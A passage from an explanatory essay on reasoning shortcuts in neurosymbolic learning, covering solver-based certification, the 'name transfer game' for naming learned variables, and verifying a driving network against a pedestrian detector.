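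For 21 yes/no concepts, a grid with a row and a column for each value of each concept has 42 × 42 = 1,764 entries. If the extractor can read the whole image at once, the grid needs a row and a column for every combination of values, or about 4.4 trillion entries. This is why countrss has to assume that the extractor reads each concept separately, and its result can badly mislead designers whose network doesn't. For the sum of two digits with all pairs in the data, countrss would find no shortcuts, although nearly all the DeepProbLog models that read both digits together learned one.

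*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* points out that the approach is also limited because it lists every possible combination of true concept values. A task with 18 three-valued concepts has about 387 million combinations.

The same paper describes a procedure for certifying that a task has no shortcuts, rather than estimating how many it has. The procedure takes a set of explicit rules and the intended reading of each kind of image. A solver confirms that the intended reading satisfies the rules, then excludes that reading and searches for any other that satisfies them. The task passes if there is no other.

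In the paper's example, the digits are 0 to 3, and the rules require only that the readings of 0 and 3 add up to 3, as do the readings of 1 and 2. Besides the intended reading, the solver finds seven others that use each digit once, such as one that swaps 1 and 2. The program can then repair the task by specifying how some digits must be read. Requiring the network to read 1 as 1 leaves two possibilities, and also requiring it to read 0 as 0 leaves only the intended one.

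Checking that no two concepts can be swapped doesn't guarantee that only the intended meaning fits. In the paper's example, the rules require only that each of three readings be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. The sequences (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit, but no single swap turns one into another.

The paper's main certificate covers only readings that use each concept exactly once. One task that passes has the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. But a system can still get these sums right if it reads both 2 and 4 as 3, and 3 as 2, because 3 + 2 is 5 and 3 + 3 is 6. The paper argues that the restriction misses no shortcuts when a task passes, but its own results include two shortcuts of this kind for this task and four for another that passed. Trained systems often merge concepts in this way, so designers should run the solver without the restriction,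 which the solver also allows.

The search takes under a second for tasks with 21 outputs, but no known method is fast in every case because the problem is coNP-complete. For the driving tasks, the researchers used only two to eight made-up examples, and the solver stopped after finding 10,000 shortcuts. Those results don't show how many shortcuts would remain with a full training set. With so few examples, the program could repair BDD-OIA only by pinning all 21 outputs. Enforcing a pin in training requires annotated images, so this repair amounts to annotating every concept.

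### Transferring names from people to variables

When a system learns both its concepts and its rule, nothing determines which variable should have which name. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore count the concepts as correct even if they are in a different order or a reversible code, as long as the learned rule undoes the change. For example, a variable that means "no pedestrian" is acceptable if the rule uses it with that meaning. People then have to find out which variable represents which concept.

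In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), Marconato, Passerini and Teso describe this step as a "name transfer game". A person with a vocabulary of concepts watches how a machine's unnamed variables respond as the concepts change, and tries to match the names to the variables. They call the variables aligned with the vocabulary when each one responds to a single concept in a simple enough way for this to work.

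Like the repair by renaming, the game works if the car's variables have been swapped but not if they have merged. If they have been swapped, the person adds a red light to a scene, sees that only G3 changes, and names G3 "red light". This account is consistent with McDermott's view that a name must be justified, and it adds a test for whether it is. The test can be hard to carry out using only recorded scenes, because in ordinary traffic people often cross when the cars' light is red, so one concept may rarely change without the other.

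### Proofs about pedestrians

Correct concepts matter most when people want guarantees about a network's behaviour. Formal verification tools translate a network into a logical formula and check whether any input could violate a stated property. This works directly when the property can be stated in terms of the input numbers, for example that a slight change in brightness never changes the answer. But nobody can write down in terms of pixels what it means for an image to contain a pedestrian.

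In neuro-symbolic verification, as Marconato and colleagues describe it, a second trained network defines the word, and the tool translates that network into the formula too. If *D* is this detector and *C* is the network that drives the car, the property might be:

For every image *x*, if *D*(*x*) = "pedestrian", then *C*(*x*) = "stop".

A proof that the car stops whenever *D* turns on covers every possible image, which no test could do. But the proof doesn't establish what *D* detects. If *D* responds to red lights, the engineers have proved that the car stops at red lights. If *D* never turns on, the property holds even for a car that never stops.

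Tests of the detector can fill this gap. Once the property is proved, the car can drive on towards a pedestrian only if *D* misses them, so

P(car goes | pedestrian) ≤ P(*D* is off | pedestrian).

If *D* detects the pedestrian in each of 300 independent images, the engineers can be 95% confident that the car fails to stop for at most about 1% of pedestrians in images like those. Testing the car itself on the same 300 images would give the same bound, but the proof lets the engineers reuse one well-tested detector for every new version of the driving network that passes the proof.

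### How much of the objection remains

For some tasks, these methods answer the objection. If someone replaced the names of the ten digits with meaningless symbols, the addition rule and the training examples would still determine which symbol stands for images of 7. A designer who has the network read each digit separately can know this before training starts. Nobody can know in advance what an unnamed neuron in a language model will track, so it is sometimes easier to find out what a component tracks when it is named.

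The driving rule doesn't determine its symbols in this way, so the designers have to add something that does. They can mostly add information about the concepts in another form, such as labelled images, answers to a second task or an object detector. Labelling a few images still takes much less work than annotating a whole data set, and checking those labels is easier than working out what millions of weights do. The assumption that only the listed concepts affect the answer is harder to check. A solver can prove that no other reading of the listed concepts fits the rule, but it can't detect that drivers in the training data also stopped for balls.
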